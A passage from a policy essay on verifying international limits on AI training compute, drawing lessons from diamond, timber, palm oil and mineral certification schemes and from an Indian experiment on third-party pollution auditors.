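A higher limit is easier to enforce but permits larger training runs, and better algorithms would gradually let developers do more within it. There may be no limit that is both low enough to be safe and high enough for searches to find undeclared sites reliably.

For any given size of site, a verifier can work out how much a fruitless search ought to reassure anyone. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the country has a hidden site of that size, and let *d* be the chance that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the remaining probability is:

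**probability after the search = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]**

| Probability before the search | After, if d = 25% | After, if d = 50% | After, if d = 80% | After, if d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 16% | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 43% | 33% | 17% | 5% |

Site certificates do not appear in the formula. Perfect certification of every declared campus would leave the probability of a hidden one at its pre-search level, or raise it slightly, because strict checks at declared sites give a violator more reason to use an undeclared one. The certificates are evidence about the country as a whole only once the search has made a hidden site unlikely.

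If a verifier initially sees a 20% chance that a hidden site exists and wants that chance to be no more than 5% after a search finds nothing, the search must have about an 80% chance of finding a site that does exist. A verifier who starts at 50% needs a search with about a 95% chance. Washington and Beijing would probably start closer to 50%.

Nobody has measured *d* for hidden AI sites. The closest published number is Epoch AI's assumption that authorities and journalists have detected about 25% of the compute diverted to China, with a range from 10% to 80%. Epoch AI based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If a search with a 25% chance of detection found nothing, a 20% suspicion that a country has a hidden site would fall only to 16%, and site certificates would give other states little information about the country as a whole. A search under an agreement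 that provides factory records and a right to visit suspected sites should do better. Repeating the search each year would help only if later searches used new methods or new informants.

Before signing an agreement, states could roughly estimate what share of undeclared sites a search would find. Several companies could give a referee the locations of undisclosed data centers, and search teams could try to find them using the methods the agreement would allow. This test would overstate the detection rate, because the owners of those sites had not tried to deceive a foreign intelligence service. For a harder test, a government could disguise a few of its own sites and see how many an allied team found.

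The verifier could publish the search's limits along with the certificates. The IAEA similarly indicates the scope of its conclusions by referring to either "declared" or "all" nuclear material. For Malaysia, the verifier might state that inspectors had accounted for the chips at all ten declared campuses, and that a search with an 80% chance of finding any other site with more than 10,000 chips had found none. A government worried about sites with 1,000 chips would know that the statement did not cover them.

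## What certificates issued by states have shown: diamonds and timber

In the Malaysian example, an outside verifier does the checking and writes the certificate. Governments have often preferred to issue certificates themselves and accept each other's. Diamonds and timber are two well-documented cases in which the exporting state certifies the goods and importing states can turn away goods without papers.

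### From the mine to the sealed parcel

In the 1990s, rebels in Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia paid for their wars partly with diamonds. Campaigners demanded regulation, the diamond industry feared a boycott, and exporting governments wanted to protect their income. *A blunt tool for a delicate task* (Beevor, 2024) describes how these interests produced the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme for rough (uncut) diamonds that began in 2003. Only states vote in it, while industry and campaign groups take part as observers.

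The scheme works like this:

1. Each state sets up controls over its own mines and dealers, names export and import authorities, and sets penalties. The scheme's founding document, the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008) in the version annexed to EU law, calls for controls that keep conflict diamonds out of shipments.
2. A government office verifies the source of stones offered for export and packs them in a tamper-resistant container, according to guidance from the Responsible Jewellery Council, an industry standards body.
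3. The office issues a numbered certificate that describes the parcel and names the country of origin.
4. The importing state checks the container and the certificate. The EU admits a parcel only if it comes from a participating country, in a sealed container and with a valid certificate, according to AWDC's *Rough diamonds*, a guide from Antwerp's diamond trade body.
5. Participants exchange production and trade statistics, and visiting teams review each other's controls.

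A Kimberley Process certificate names a country but not a mine, so anyone who relies on it has to trust the state's controls on the diamonds before officials sealed the container. Other participants can sometimes expose a state whose controls are poor. In 2004 the scheme suspended the Republic of Congo, whose officials had regularly certified stones smuggled in from neighbouring countries.

Supporters credit the Kimberley Process, the certification scheme for rough diamonds, with cutting conflict diamonds from 4% to 1% of legal sales, though these figures come partly from the industry. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the scheme started, so peace probably explains a good part of the fall. The scheme also brought nearly all producing and trading countries into one system, which makes suspension costly for a member country.

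However, each certificate covers only a single transaction. A dealer in Dubai who buys Central African stones and sells them to Antwerp does not have to pass on the original certificate. The dealer may also combine them with stones from elsewhere in a "mixed origin" parcel, and Beevor found effectively no oversight of how traders assemble these parcels. Cut and polished stones need no certificate.

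Customs officers may also struggle to recognise a valid certificate, because each state designs its own. The World Diamond Council, an industry body, attributes the differing designs to the UN resolution behind the scheme, which asked for a system based mainly on national systems.

### Which diamonds count

The Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebels use to finance wars against legitimate governments. It does not define "legitimate government", and it does not count diamonds that pay for a government's own violence as conflict diamonds.

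In November 2008 Zimbabwe's army seized the Marange diamond fields. Human Rights Watch documented at least 107 deaths in the operation, and other sources put the number above 200. The army then forced people, including children, to work, while Marange diamonds left the country with lawful certificates. Zimbabwe promised reforms in 2009, but the army stayed in control. In November 2011 the Kimberley Process approved a new deal that let the exports continue. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped found the scheme, left it the following month.

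The Marange certificates could be accurate under the scheme's definition because the army was not a rebel movement. An AI agreement limited to civilian training would similarly exclude military runs.

Campaigners have tried for years to widen the definition of conflict diamonds, but the Kimberley Process decides by consensus, so governments that a wider definition would affect can block it. Consensus can also keep a restriction in place. It helped stop a proposal to let more districts of the Central African Republic export diamonds. States that draft a compute agreement under similar rules would probably keep their first definition for a long time.

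### Approved zones in the Central African Republic

The Central African Republic is a close precedent for certifying part of a country when the government does not control the rest. Most of its diamonds lie in river deposits in the west and the east, where miners dig by hand. Its leaders have also repeatedly switched between rebellion and government, and the Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as those that finance rebels. In 2003 François Bozizé's rebels, who had exploited diamonds, captured Bangui, the capital. The Kimberley Process suspended the country for two months, then readmitted it because Bozizé was now president.

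Ten years later a rebel coalition called Séléka overthrew him. The Kimberley Process suspended the Central African Republic on 23 May 2013, but a year later participants learned that the country's stones were still appearing in international shipments, according to the Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on ensuring that diamonds from the Central African Republic* (2014). UN experts estimated that smugglers had taken out 140,000 carats worth $24 million since the ban, as Fin24's *Gold diamonds fuelling conflict in Africa* (2014) reported. In May 2014 Belgian authorities seized 6,634 carats that had arrived through the United Arab Emirates with Kimberley certificates naming the Democratic Republic of the Congo as their origin. The UN experts believed that some came from rebel areas of the Central African Republic.

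The suspension banned exports but not purchases, so local buying houses, which buy diamonds from miners to export, built up stocks. According to Global Witness' *A Game of Stones*, one of them, Sodiam, held 70,845 carats by September 2015, including roughly 6,400 bought in the east. Sodiam denies ever buying conflict diamonds.

Miners in calmer districts had lost their legal market too. In 2015 Kimberley Process participants therefore agreed on a narrower measure, the *Operational Framework for Resumption of Exports of Rough Diamonds*. A district could export again if the government controlled it, no armed group systematically interfered with the diamond trade, people and goods could move freely, and the required monitoring was in place. A national committee proposed each zone, and an outside team of government, industry and civil society experts had to agree. Either group could later declare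 that the zone no longer complied.

Within an approved zone, local officials registered each sale and photographed the stones. An anti-fraud unit escorted them to Bangui in tamper-resistant bags, and buying houses had to store stones from different places separately. The outside team then examined each parcel proposed for export and compared it with the region's "footprint", its usual mix of sizes, colours and clarity. Western and eastern diamonds have distinct footprints (Verbruggen, 2022).

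Berberati, in the south-west, became the first approved zone in April 2016, according to Diamond World, a trade publication. In June Bin Sulayem (2016), who chaired the Kimberley Process that year, announced that the team had cleared a first shipment of about 3,700 carats. By 2019 there were eight zones. Beevor's figures, with one for 2018 from LandLinks, an American development programme's website, show how slowly legal exports recovered:

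| Year | Legal exports (carats) | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 365,917 | The whole country may export |
| 2016 | 10,653 | Approved zones only, with outside inspection before export |
| 2018 | 11,526 | The same |
| 2022 | 118,044 | Approved zones only, with outside inspection after export |

The 2018 figure apparently leaves out old stocks, which buying houses were also allowed to sell that year. In 2017, the five zones approved by then produced an estimated 164,000 carats. New legal exports in 2018 were therefore about 7% of that amount.

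Slow checks were one reason. The outside team had agreed to clear exports within a week, according to JCK, an American jewellery magazine, but parcels sometimes waited one to three months. Buying houses ran short of cash and closed most of their provincial offices. Esmenjaud, De Groof and colleagues (2018) told the UN Security Council in *Midterm report of the Panel of Experts on the Central African Republic* that miners in the west then had to stop work or sell illegally. The outside team blamed missing documents for the delays. Whoever was at fault, miners whose diamonds met the rules lost their legal buyers. Honest data center customers could also leave certified sites if approvals took months and they could find enough chips elsewhere.

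### Smuggling between the zones

Global Witness investigated the new zones by posing online as a diamond buyer. Five of the seven dealers it spoke to openly discussed smuggling. One said a buyer could take stones from Bria, in the east, to Bangui and export them from there. The sample is small, and dealers may exaggerate to make a sale, but the route was plausible because someone only had to add the eastern stones to a western parcel before officials sealed the bag. A former UN expert told Beevor that some officials in Bangui had at times encouraged this.

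The footprint test, which was meant to catch such parcels, could at best distinguish eastern stones from western ones. Stones from an unapproved western district would probably pass, which is one reason Global Witness wanted inspectors to approve individual mines instead of whole districts.

Better checks between zones would have stopped only part of the smuggling. Beevor reports that most smuggled stones went straight to a neighbouring country, usually Cameroon, and often on to Dubai. These stones never entered an approved zone or needed a certificate from Bangui.

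In November 2019 the Kimberley Process let the government certify exports from the eight zones without waiting for outside approval, initially for a one-year trial, according to Rapaport's *KP Gives CAR More Export Freedom*. The outside team would inspect photographs afterwards. A former member of the team told Beevor that the pictures were often too poor to judge and arrived months late, after traders had dispersed the stones. Smugglers may also have learned to assemble parcels with the expected footprint.

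Legal exports still grew. The UN Panel of Experts on the Central African Republic (2023) believed that at least half of the country's diamonds now left legally. Beevor considers smuggling far worse than before 2013, when experts estimated it at 10–20% of production or less. Both claims can be right, because up to half of the diamonds could still be smuggled. Easier certification brought more of the trade into legal channels, but it also made each certificate weaker evidence that a stone came from an approved zone.

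The Kimberley Process lifted its remaining restrictions on diamonds from the Central African Republic in November 2024. According to *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*, by the Belgian research institute IPIS, a review team had visited that September, but the debate was largely political and paid little attention to reports of insecurity around the mines. Armed groups still dominated the north-east and exploited its diamonds. IPIS is not a neutral observer, because it belongs to the civil society coalition that opposed simply lifting the embargo. On its account, the north-east would have failed the 2015 conditions, but its diamonds now qualify for the same certificate as Berberati's. After the decision, no diamonds anywhere were officially classed as conflict diamonds, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*.

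IPIS interviewed miners, traders and officials for *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic* and concluded that the embargo had often hurt miners more than armed groups. Many miners switched to gold, which was not embargoed and also came to fund the fighting.

### Indonesia's timber licences

The Kimberley Process admitted countries and reviewed their controls later, whereas the EU's timber scheme withholds recognition until a country's controls work. The EU's 2003 action plan on Forest Law Enforcement, Governance and Trade (FLEGT) invites producer countries to negotiate agreements. A partner country has to build a system that checks whether its timber is legal, and once the EU accepts the system, the country can issue a FLEGT licence for each shipment. Under the EU's timber rules of 2013, importers of licensed timber did not have to investigate its legality themselves,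 which gave exporters a commercial reason to want the licence.

Indonesia was the first country to reach the licensing stage. It had to decide which of its many forest laws counted, trace logs from the forest to the port, accredit private auditors, and set up a system for issuing licences. Local campaign groups gained a formal role as monitors. The government's licence covers a shipment, but it depends on the auditors' checks of individual logging concessions, sawmills and exporters.

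The negotiations began in 2007, the two sides signed an agreement in 2013, and Indonesia issued its first licences in November 2016. This took nearly ten years, even though Indonesia's government wanted the European market and had foreign help. Other countries took longer. Ghana signed its agreement in 2009 and began licensing only in 2025. If training compute doubled every six months, it would grow about a millionfold in ten years, so a compute agreement could not take ten years over its first standard.

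In 2015 the European Court of Auditors criticised the slow progress of the whole programme, which had not yet produced a licence. A European Commission review in 2021 found that the agreements had improved forest governance and given the public more say, but it found no clear evidence that they had reduced illegal logging. The review covered all the partner countries, most of which had no working licences, so it is weak evidence against Indonesia's system. Indonesia's loss of primary forest fell after 2016, but limits on new concessions, wetter weather and palm oil prices may explain much of the fall.

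Investigators have also found that traders can evade the Indonesian checks. Small landowners can declare the origin of their timber themselves, so traders can pass off logs from elsewhere as theirs. Environmental groups have reported that some companies caught with illegal timber kept their legality certificates. A licence means only that the timber met Indonesian law, which can allow a company to clear natural forest for a plantation.

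In 2020 Indonesia's trade ministry nearly ended the system by issuing a decree that would have let exporters ship timber without the legality documents. The ministry withdrew the decree before it took effect, after protests at home and warnings from the EU. A single ministry could still put the licence at risk after thirteen years of joint work, although that work had made the licence valuable enough for others to defend.

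### Country classes and the coordinates of plots

The EU's deforestation regulation of 2023 combines a judgement on the country with evidence about individual places. It covers wood, palm oil, soya, cattle, cocoa, coffee and rubber. A company that brings these goods to the EU market has to show that they are legal and that nobody cleared forest to produce them after 31 December 2020. A FLEGT licence now proves only that timber is legal. The company normally also has to supply the coordinates of every plot of land where the goods were produced, with a mapped outline for most plots above four hectares.

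The European Commission also puts each country in a risk class, which determines the share of companies dealing in its goods that authorities must check each year: 1% for low-risk countries, 3% for standard-risk and 9% for high-risk. In its first list, published in May 2025, only Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia were high-risk, while Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia were standard-risk. Critics thought the list reflected foreign policy more than deforestation, since all four high-risk countries were under sanctions and Brazil loses far more tropical forest than any of them.

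The regulation was due to apply from the end of 2024, but the EU has postponed it twice. An amendment of December 2025 moved the date to 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and to 30 June 2027 for most smaller ones. It also reduced the paperwork, for instance by letting many small producers in low-risk countries file a single declaration. So far the regulation provides a detailed design and evidence of political resistance, but no results.

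The design would need to change to suit training sites. Coordinates are strong evidence about forests because anyone with a satellite image can see whether the trees are gone, but for a data center they only help a verifier find the building.

The checking rates are also designed for thousands of companies. If inspectors checked 3% of Malaysia's ten campuses a year, they would visit one campus about every three years. With so few sites, inspectors could visit every campus, and an agreement could use the country's risk class to set how many randomly chosen records they test at each one.

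A dishonest trader can attach the coordinates of a clean plot to beans grown on deforested land, but only up to the amount that the clean plot could plausibly have grown. A training site's computing capacity sets a similar limit. The Malaysian campus performs about 10^26 FLOP in a month, so its operator could not credibly claim to have trained a model there with 3×10^26 FLOP in the same month. An operator could falsely attribute much more training to a half-empty campus.

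### Stones, chips and models

A diamond parcel at least leaves its country of origin with a certificate attached, though the paper may go no further than the first buyer. For compute, the closest equivalent to the diamond is the chip, and a trained model resembles neither:

| | Rough diamond | AI chip | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the owner pass it on and still keep it? | No | No | Yes, by copying it |
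| How does it cross a border? | In a pocket, vehicle or aircraft | As freight | Through a cable or on a disk |
| What evidence of origin does it carry? | Sometimes a regional footprint | A serial number to compare with factory records | No physical trace of the site |
| When does a certificate stop matching it? | At the first resale, or when somebody cuts the stone | When a sale goes unrecorded | When somebody changes the file |

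IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer* (2025) argues against using the scheme as a model for other minerals. A certificate for chips could avoid some of the scheme's weaknesses if it listed serial numbers and stayed with each chip through every resale.

Seizing a copy of a model achieves much less, because the developer still has the original. The 810-gigabyte checkpoint mentioned earlier fits on one hard drive and takes about 11 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. A verifier could record the hash of the finished model at the Malaysian campus, so that anyone who later received the same file could match it to the certificate. But fine-tuning the model, or even rounding its weights, produces a file with a different hash. A developer can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. An agreement would have to state whether the certificate, or the violation,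 also applies to models derived in these ways. Researchers can sometimes tell that one model was derived from another, but they cannot tell at which site either was trained.

The evidence therefore has to come from the site during training. If this worked, it would be better evidence than a diamond's footprint. A dealer with an eastern diamond only had to get it into the bag before the bag was sealed. By contrast, suppose the Paris developer trained a model at an uncertified campus and claimed that the Malaysian campus had done the work. The developer would need records whose hashes the verifier had already received during the supposed run, and enough unexplained chip-hours at the Malaysian campus to account for the run.

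The check works only if the developer claims to have trained its model at a certified site. Rebels have to sell their diamonds to buy weapons, which lets buyers ask for a certificate, whereas an army can use its own model without selling it, so no buyer is there to ask.

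## What certificates for single sites have shown: palm oil, forests and minerals

Some customers of companies that sell palm oil, timber or tin want to know where the goods came from, and private organisations have built certification schemes on that demand. The schemes certify one plantation, forest or smelter at a time, and their record is the closest evidence on how certificates for individual data centers might work. Armies lack this source of demand because they have no customers for their models.

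### From the standard to suspension

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), founded in 2004, runs the main palm oil scheme. It has 6,106 active members in 105 countries and territories, according to *Sustainable palm oil certification inadvertently affects production efficiency in Malaysia*, and certifies around a fifth of the world's palm oil. Each certificate covers a mill and the plantations that supply it:

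1. Growers, traders, manufacturers and campaign groups negotiate a standard. It forbids new plantings that replaced primary forest, or land of high conservation value, after November 2005. It also requires the consent of local communities and restricts planting on peat.
2. A company announces that it will seek a certificate and hires an accredited audit firm.
3. The auditors read its records, visit a sample of plantations, and interview workers and neighbours.
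4. If they find a serious breach, the company has about three months to correct it. Minor breaches can usually wait until the next yearly visit.
5. The audit firm issues a certificate for five years and suspends it if a serious breach continues. A suspended company can still sell its oil, but not as certified.

The standard is a compromise between industry and campaigners. It long allowed growers to clear logged and degraded forest outside protected areas, as Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2017) explain in *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*. The standard had no strong rules against deforestation until late 2018. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, follows much the same steps for logging concessions and other managed forests.

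Smelter audits mostly examine purchases. Under a programme of the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, auditors check whether smelters of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold know where their ore came from and whether the trade paid armed groups. The programme concentrates on smelters because there are only a few hundred of them, compared with a huge number of mines supplying them and an even larger number of factories using their metal. Once a smelter has mixed and melted the ore, its origin is practically impossible to detect in the metal.

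The auditors therefore compare purchases, stocks and sales. If a smelter bought ore containing 600 tonnes of tin and sold 700 tonnes of metal without reducing its stocks, at least 100 tonnes came from undeclared sources. Inspectors at the Malaysian campus would do the same calculation with chip-hours.

### Four ways to sell certified oil

A plantation's certificate is of little use to a soap maker unless somebody tracks the oil after it leaves the mill. The rules for doing so are called chain-of-custody models. Take a refinery that buys 1,000 tonnes of oil: 100 from certified mill A, 200 from certified mill B and 700 from uncertified mills. Ignoring losses, it has four options:

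| Model | What happens to the oil | What a buyer can get | Equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Mill A's oil stays apart from all other oil | 100 tonnes traceable to mill A | A model trained entirely at one certified campus |
| Segregated | The refinery mixes A and B but keeps the rest out | 300 tonnes, all from certified mills | A model trained at two certified campuses |
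| Mass balance | The refinery mixes everything | 300 tonnes sold with a certified claim, whatever they physically contain | A model with 30% of its training at certified campuses |
| Book and claim | The mills sell their oil as ordinary oil and sell credits separately | Credits for 300 tonnes, which a company anywhere can buy | A model trained anywhere, with credits from a certified campus |

Only identity preservation and segregation have a useful equivalent under a limit on training runs. Mass balance makes sense for palm oil because the damage adds up over many tonnes, so if buyers pay for 300 tonnes of better farming, it hardly matters who receives which tonne. But a limit on training applies to a single model. If the Paris developer does 3×10^24 FLOP at a certified campus and the rest elsewhere, the verifier knows only that the total is at least 3×10^24. Credits would be even less informative,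 since honest work in Malaysia doesn't show how much compute went into a model trained in another country.

A certificate for a model would therefore have to cover its whole history, including any checkpoint it started from.

### Certified plantations with little forest to lose

Satellite images allow a much better test of palm oil certificates than anyone has managed for diamond certificates. Carlson and colleagues mapped 2,331 Indonesian plantations and tracked their forests and fires from 2001 to 2015. Of the plantations, 163 supplied mills that were certified or had formally announced that they would seek certification.

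Certified plantations may differ from uncertified ones because certification changes how companies behave, or because companies that already meet the standard are the ones that apply. A simple comparison can't separate these explanations, so the researchers matched certified plantations with uncertified ones that had similar characteristics, including past deforestation, and compared how the two groups changed over time.

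Carlson and colleagues estimate that certification cut deforestation by 33%, from an expected 9.8% a year to 6.6%. The reduction was concentrated in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, and they found no significant effect in Sumatra. They also found no convincing evidence of an effect on fires or on forest clearing on peat, though the peat sample was small. The 33% estimate counts only land with more than 90% tree cover as forest, and the effect was no longer significant when the researchers lowered that threshold to 60% or 30%.

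The differences between certified and other plantations came much more from which plantations were certified than from certification itself. In 2000, forest covered 12% of the land in certified plantations and 36% in the others. By 2015, certified plantations held 330 square kilometres of forest, less than 1% of what remained in all Indonesian oil palm plantations. The researchers estimate that certification had saved about 21 square kilometres by then. Plantations in Kalimantan and Sumatra lost almost 24,000 square kilometres between 2000 and 2015, although the first Indonesian certificate was issued only in 2009.

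Some of this selection is not deliberate. A plantation needs a working mill before it can qualify, so older plantations, which have usually finished clearing their land, tend to be certified first. But companies also choose the order in which they certify their plantations. Only 34 of the 59 RSPO member companies in the study had certified any plantations. The RSPO asks members for a dated plan to certify their remaining plantations, but sets no common deadline.

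An AI company could use the same freedom. If the Texas operator had three campuses in Malaysia, it could get accurate certificates for the two that only answer customers' requests and keep postponing certification of the third, where developers train large models. To prevent this, an agreement would have to make the operator list all its sites and set a date by which each must qualify or stop training.

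Companies may also have cleared forest early because they knew the rules would soon bind them. When Carlson and colleagues matched plantations only on their history up to 2003, before the RSPO existed, certified plantations had 36% more deforestation than expected four to eight years before certification. The later reduction in deforestation was 20% and no longer statistically significant. Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues later replaced one of the study's supplementary tables in *Correction to Supporting Information*, but the corrected version still supports the 20% estimate. The early clearing might instead reflect the normal development of a new plantation, and the researchers treat the idea that companies were trying to get ahead of the rules as speculation.

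Developers would have a similar incentive to finish their largest runs before a compute limit took effect. An agreement could require that existing models be registered on the day it is signed, so that nobody could later pass off a forbidden model as an old one.

### High compliance and no measurable effect

Even perfect compliance does not show that a rule changed anything. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) examines companies' pledges not to produce or buy palm oil from newly cleared land. It separates whether suppliers kept to the rule from whether they cleared less forest than they would have without it. These pledges are not certificates, but the same distinction applies to certificates.

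Stigler and colleagues compared 328 plantation concessions linked to mill owners with a pledge and 164 linked to owners without one. Between 2001–2012 and 2018–2020, average deforestation fell from 7.1% a year to 0.48% in the first group and from 7.1% to 0.62% in the second. The pledges were associated with an extra reduction of about 0.1 percentage points, well within the margin of error. They suggest that companies without pledges also cleared less forest because they had little accessible forest left, palm oil was cheap, and the government had restricted new plantations.

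They do not conclude that companies should drop their pledges, which might matter more if prices rose. Some growers without a pledge may also have protected forest to keep potential buyers, so the comparison may understate the effect of pledges.

A compute agreement could produce the same pattern. If serving customers were more profitable than training large models, every certified campus might stay below 10^25 FLOP without the certificate influencing anyone. This would matter little at first to a rival state, which mainly wants to know that the forbidden runs are not happening. It would matter once training became more attractive, because the certificate would then have to hold back operators who wanted to break the limit.

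An evaluation would need uncertified sites for comparison, and there would be none if every campus had to have a certificate from the first day. States could create a comparison group by introducing the checks in stages and choosing the order by lot. With perhaps 200 large campuses worldwide, such a trial could detect only fairly large effects.

### Mixed results in logging

Studies of forest certification also give mixed results. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) uses village-level data to compare FSC-certified logging concessions in Kalimantan with similar uncertified ones. It estimates that between 2000 and 2008 certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and the incidence of air pollution by 31%. Certification had no significant effect on fires or the undisturbed core of the forest, and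 holes within the forest grew by an average of 4 square kilometres.

A 2018 study in Mexico by Allen Blackman and colleagues found that FSC certification had no significant effect on deforestation. Carlson and colleagues cite several studies of logging, tree plantations and coffee that found reductions of 2–25%, and several others that found no effect. Certifying individual sites can evidently change behaviour, but the result depends on the place and on how much damage the site would otherwise have done.

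### Where the activity goes instead

Leakage occurs when a restricted activity moves from certified to uncertified places. Stigler and colleagues summarise research on palm oil which found that lower deforestation under RSPO certification was offset by more clearing on land outside Indonesia's official State Forest. Around certified mills, certification helped forests outside the plantations in some government land zones and harmed them in others.

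The evidence on minerals is less direct. A 2010 US law required listed companies to investigate whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours. Many companies relied on smelter audits to find out, and some buyers avoided the region. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim compared conflict across Congolese territories before and after the law in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017). They found that after the law armed groups looted civilians more, and fighting shifted towards gold-mining areas, which the new controls barely reached. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office concluded that the disclosure rule had not improved peace and security in Congo.

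Neither finding isolates the effect of the smelter audits, because the law coincided with an informal boycott and with a mining ban by the Congolese government, and armed groups had many other reasons to fight. No good evaluation of the audits' own effect seems to exist.

Even an honest smelter auditor also depends on evidence from the mines. Global Witness reported in 2022 that traders in eastern Congo had attached official tags to minerals from mines outside the approved system. The tagging scheme's operators disputed this. If the tags were false, a smelter could have had complete papers for ore from unapproved mines.

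Selection, effect and leakage together determine what certificates achieve overall:

**overall reduction = share of the activity at certified sites × reduction there × (1 − leakage)**

The share is the fraction of all forbidden training that would have taken place at the certified sites if they had no certificates. Suppose it is 60%, the certificates prevent 80% of those runs at these sites, and half of the prevented runs move to uncertified sites. Forbidden training then falls by 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 24%. If 90% of the prevented runs move, it falls by only about 5%.

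Leakage could well be higher for compute than for palm oil. A grower who clears forest elsewhere needs new land, roads and years for the oil palms to mature, while a developer can send a checkpoint to another campus in minutes.

### What happened when factories hired their own auditors

Under the palm oil scheme, a grower usually hires and pays the firm that audits it. An auditor who often finds breaches may lose clients to one who doesn't. The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories had to undergo yearly environmental audits. The factories chose the auditors, who measured air and water pollution on three visits a year and sent their findings to the state's pollution regulator.

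Auditors needed suitable degrees, could serve the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Despite these seemingly strict rules, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit when the measurements for a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator. Their sample was 473 factories in two industrial regions. They drew lots to place roughly half in the new system for two years, which changed four things:

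- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

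To compare the systems, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some factories that still hired their own auditors:

| | Factory hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that the repeat measurements placed there | 19% | 14% |

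Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the dust limit, but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same season reported more pollution at factories in the new one. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' skill or character. Duflo and colleagues could not measure the four changes separately, and they argue that they depend on each other. Higher pay alone would let auditors pocket the difference, and repeat checks alone would leave them with a reason to please the client who might rehire them. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which is weaker evidence that the bonus helped.

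Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mainly because the dirtiest plants had reduced their water pollution. Part of this difference came from a few extremely polluting factories in the comparison group, and it shrank to 0.11–0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

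The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. It issued a closure warning or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than 50%. Accurate audits changed behaviour where a violation was likely to bring a severe penalty. If a compute agreement punished only runs far above 10^25 FLOP, developers would have little reason to avoid slightly exceeding that threshold.

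More frequent inspections reduced pollution less than better audits did. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, published by the same researchers in 2018, describes a parallel trial in Gujarat in which the regulator visited some factories about twice as often. The regulator issued more citations, but average pollution fell only slightly. No independent team appears to have repeated the audit experiment elsewhere, so the evidence for the full package comes from two years in one Indian state.

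Governments have copied parts of it. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong. Factories pay a fixed price for the audits. India issued national audit rules on 29 August 2025, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that these rules also call for random assignment and bar auditors with financial or family ties to the project. However, Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that they leave payment to later government guidelines and do not mention the conflict of interest it can create.

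### Who should choose and pay an AI site's auditor

The Gujarat results suggest that an independent body should draw the auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms, and that operators should pay a fixed fee into a common fund, which pays the auditor whatever the findings. The fee has to cover the actual work, and a separate team has to repeat some of the checks without warning. Auditors whose results are contradicted by the repeat checks should lose pay and eventually their place on the list.

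The operator of the Malaysian campus would still pay for the audit but could not pick a lenient firm or dismiss a strict one. Gujarat's regulator wanted accurate readings, but a host government may be sponsoring the training run, so the government should not control the draw or the fund either. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country could contribute firms to the list, and every team could include at least one auditor from each side.

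If the companies chose and paid the external auditors under the White House accord, those auditors would have the same weakness as the ones in Gujarat's old system, whatever professional standards they followed.

A very low price can be an early sign that an audit firm will skip work. On the earlier estimates, monthly visits by a team of six would cost about $290,000–470,000 a year per campus in inspectors' pay. A firm that offered to do them for $100,000 would either be losing money or skipping much of the work.

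Only a small share of audits has to be repeated. If ten campuses are audited monthly, repeating a random 20% of the audits means 24 repeats a year. An auditor who files one false report has a 20% chance of having it checked, but the chance that at least one is checked rises to 67% with five false reports (1 − 0.8^5) and 89% with ten. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter an auditor who expects the first few false reports to go unchecked.

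The experiment's second visits would be hard to repeat at AI training sites. A chimney usually still emits smoke ten days after the first visit, but a 2.9-day training run will have finished, so a second team could check the first team's work only with something like the hashed records described earlier.

Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, which took standard measurements. Few firms could judge a frontier training record, and each new firm admitted to the site would learn something about its operator. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complex settings where learning about a client takes a lot of work. A term of two or three years might suit a training site, provided the operator has no say in what work the auditor gets afterwards.

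### From single mills to whole districts

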